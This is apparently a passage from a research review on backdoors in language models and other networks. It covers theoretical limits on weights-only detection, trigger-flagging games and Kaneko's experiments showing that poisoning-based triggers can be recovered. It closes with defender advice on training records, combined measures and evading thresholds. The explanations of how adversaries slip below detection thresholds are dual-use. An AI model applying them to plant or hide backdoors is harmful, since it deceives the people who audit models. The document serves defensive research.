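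None of these white-box theorems covers a language model in which training changed every layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another 2026 result that extends computational undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, a setting closer to ordinary practice. The theorems rule out a weights-only detector that works for every network and every adversary, but they don't show that backdoors in ordinary models usually escape detection.

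### Flagging inputs instead of models

An examiner who can't recognize a backdoored model might still recognize the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The adversary chooses a function, receives a random input as the trigger, and changes the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but on almost no other input. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger must be random because an adversary who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

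With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − C·d·ε).

Here ε is the share of inputs on which the two functions may differ, C is a bounded factor, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender's failure rate is about 0.1% times C.

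Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with limited computing time can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, such a defender can't protect the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, which is broad enough to hide the change. Monitoring inputs therefore avoids some, but not all, of the limits on inspecting models.

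### Backdoors that a model has to learn

The hardest cases involve adversaries who choose the weights or the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only poison data has to rely on the network to learn the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns this into an argument for the defender:

1. The adversary labels examples according to a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers.
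2. Training on those examples produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs.
3. The training procedure is therefore an algorithm that learns the rule from labelled examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and recover the rule.

If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, an adversary can't install it by poisoning. Making the rule depend on a secret key doesn't help, because the key affects the model only through the labels.

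Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The adversary and the defender each fine-tuned the same base model on equally many examples. The table shows how accurately each separated new triggers from other inputs, with 50% as chance. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the others give averages:

| Secret rule | Adversary's model | Defender's model |
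|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard for ordinary training | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the adversary's models classified 82–87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

The argument makes the demanding assumption that the defender already has labelled triggers. Kaneko tried to obtain them by running the backdoored model and searching for inputs that activated the backdoor. This worked as well as having the true labels when triggers consisted of one or two text strings. The defender needed about three times as many examples for triggers of three to eight strings, and most attempts failed for triggers of ten.

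Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A recoverable rule needn't produce an outlier or a low effective rank. Khilar describes the token ranking's success on ordinary backdoors as an example of Kaneko's principle, but the theorem doesn't cover the adversary who defeated the ranking, because someone who controls the fine-tuning can let the trigger influence the weights through more than the labels.

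### What helps a defender

A trusted base model and several clean fine-tunes weren't enough to protect Khilar's method from an informed adversary. Training records add protection because they limit what the adversary could have done. If an auditor can verify the code, the data and the random numbers, the adversary can no longer choose the weights and can only influence them through the data, where Kaneko's argument may apply.

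Verifying the random numbers is essential because the adversary in Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature constructions runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. Proving that the training was correct takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it doesn't solve the problem for customers who rely on the supplier to choose the data and the method.

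Using several measures helps most when they rest on different assumptions. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* measures concentration, size and imbalance, and an adversary would have to make all three look normal at once. Combining stable rank, effective rank and top share gives much less protection, because all three come from the same singular values. Extra measures also add false alarms. If three measures each have a false positive rate of 1%, flagging a model when any of them raises an alarm gives a rate of up to 3%. The total variation bound also limits the combination just as it limits each measure. Evidence from running the model or inspecting its training data is therefore a better complement than another statistic of the same weights.

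Detection thresholds need testing against attackers who know both the statistic and the threshold and are trying to evade detection. The results should include how well the backdoor works and how the model performs on ordinary inputs, since an evasion that ruins either poses little threat. The final test also needs attacks that weren't used to design the detector. Khilar acknowledges having one of the evasions in mind when choosing which layers to examine, and not running a fully independent test of the final rule.

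Calibration that suits accidental failures can make deliberate ones easier to hide. If the threshold is the most extreme value among clean models, adding more clean models can only loosen it. This reduces false alarms but gives an adversary more room to stay below the threshold.

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to weaken it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. Under certain smoothness conditions, this neutralizes triggers that change the input much less than the noise does. Larger triggers can survive, and stronger noise makes the model less accurate.

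Even without an adversary, developers can make a spectral statistic less reliable as an alarm by using it to guide training. Miao and colleagues penalized changes in energy loss during training, and Hu and colleagues used alpha to set learning rates. Both uses may improve a model, but a normal value afterwards is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because training may have corrected the statistic without correcting the fault. Choosing the checkpoint with the best value also weakens the evidence, but less so. Developers who want to use a statistic as an alarm should keep it out of the training objective and checkpoint selection.
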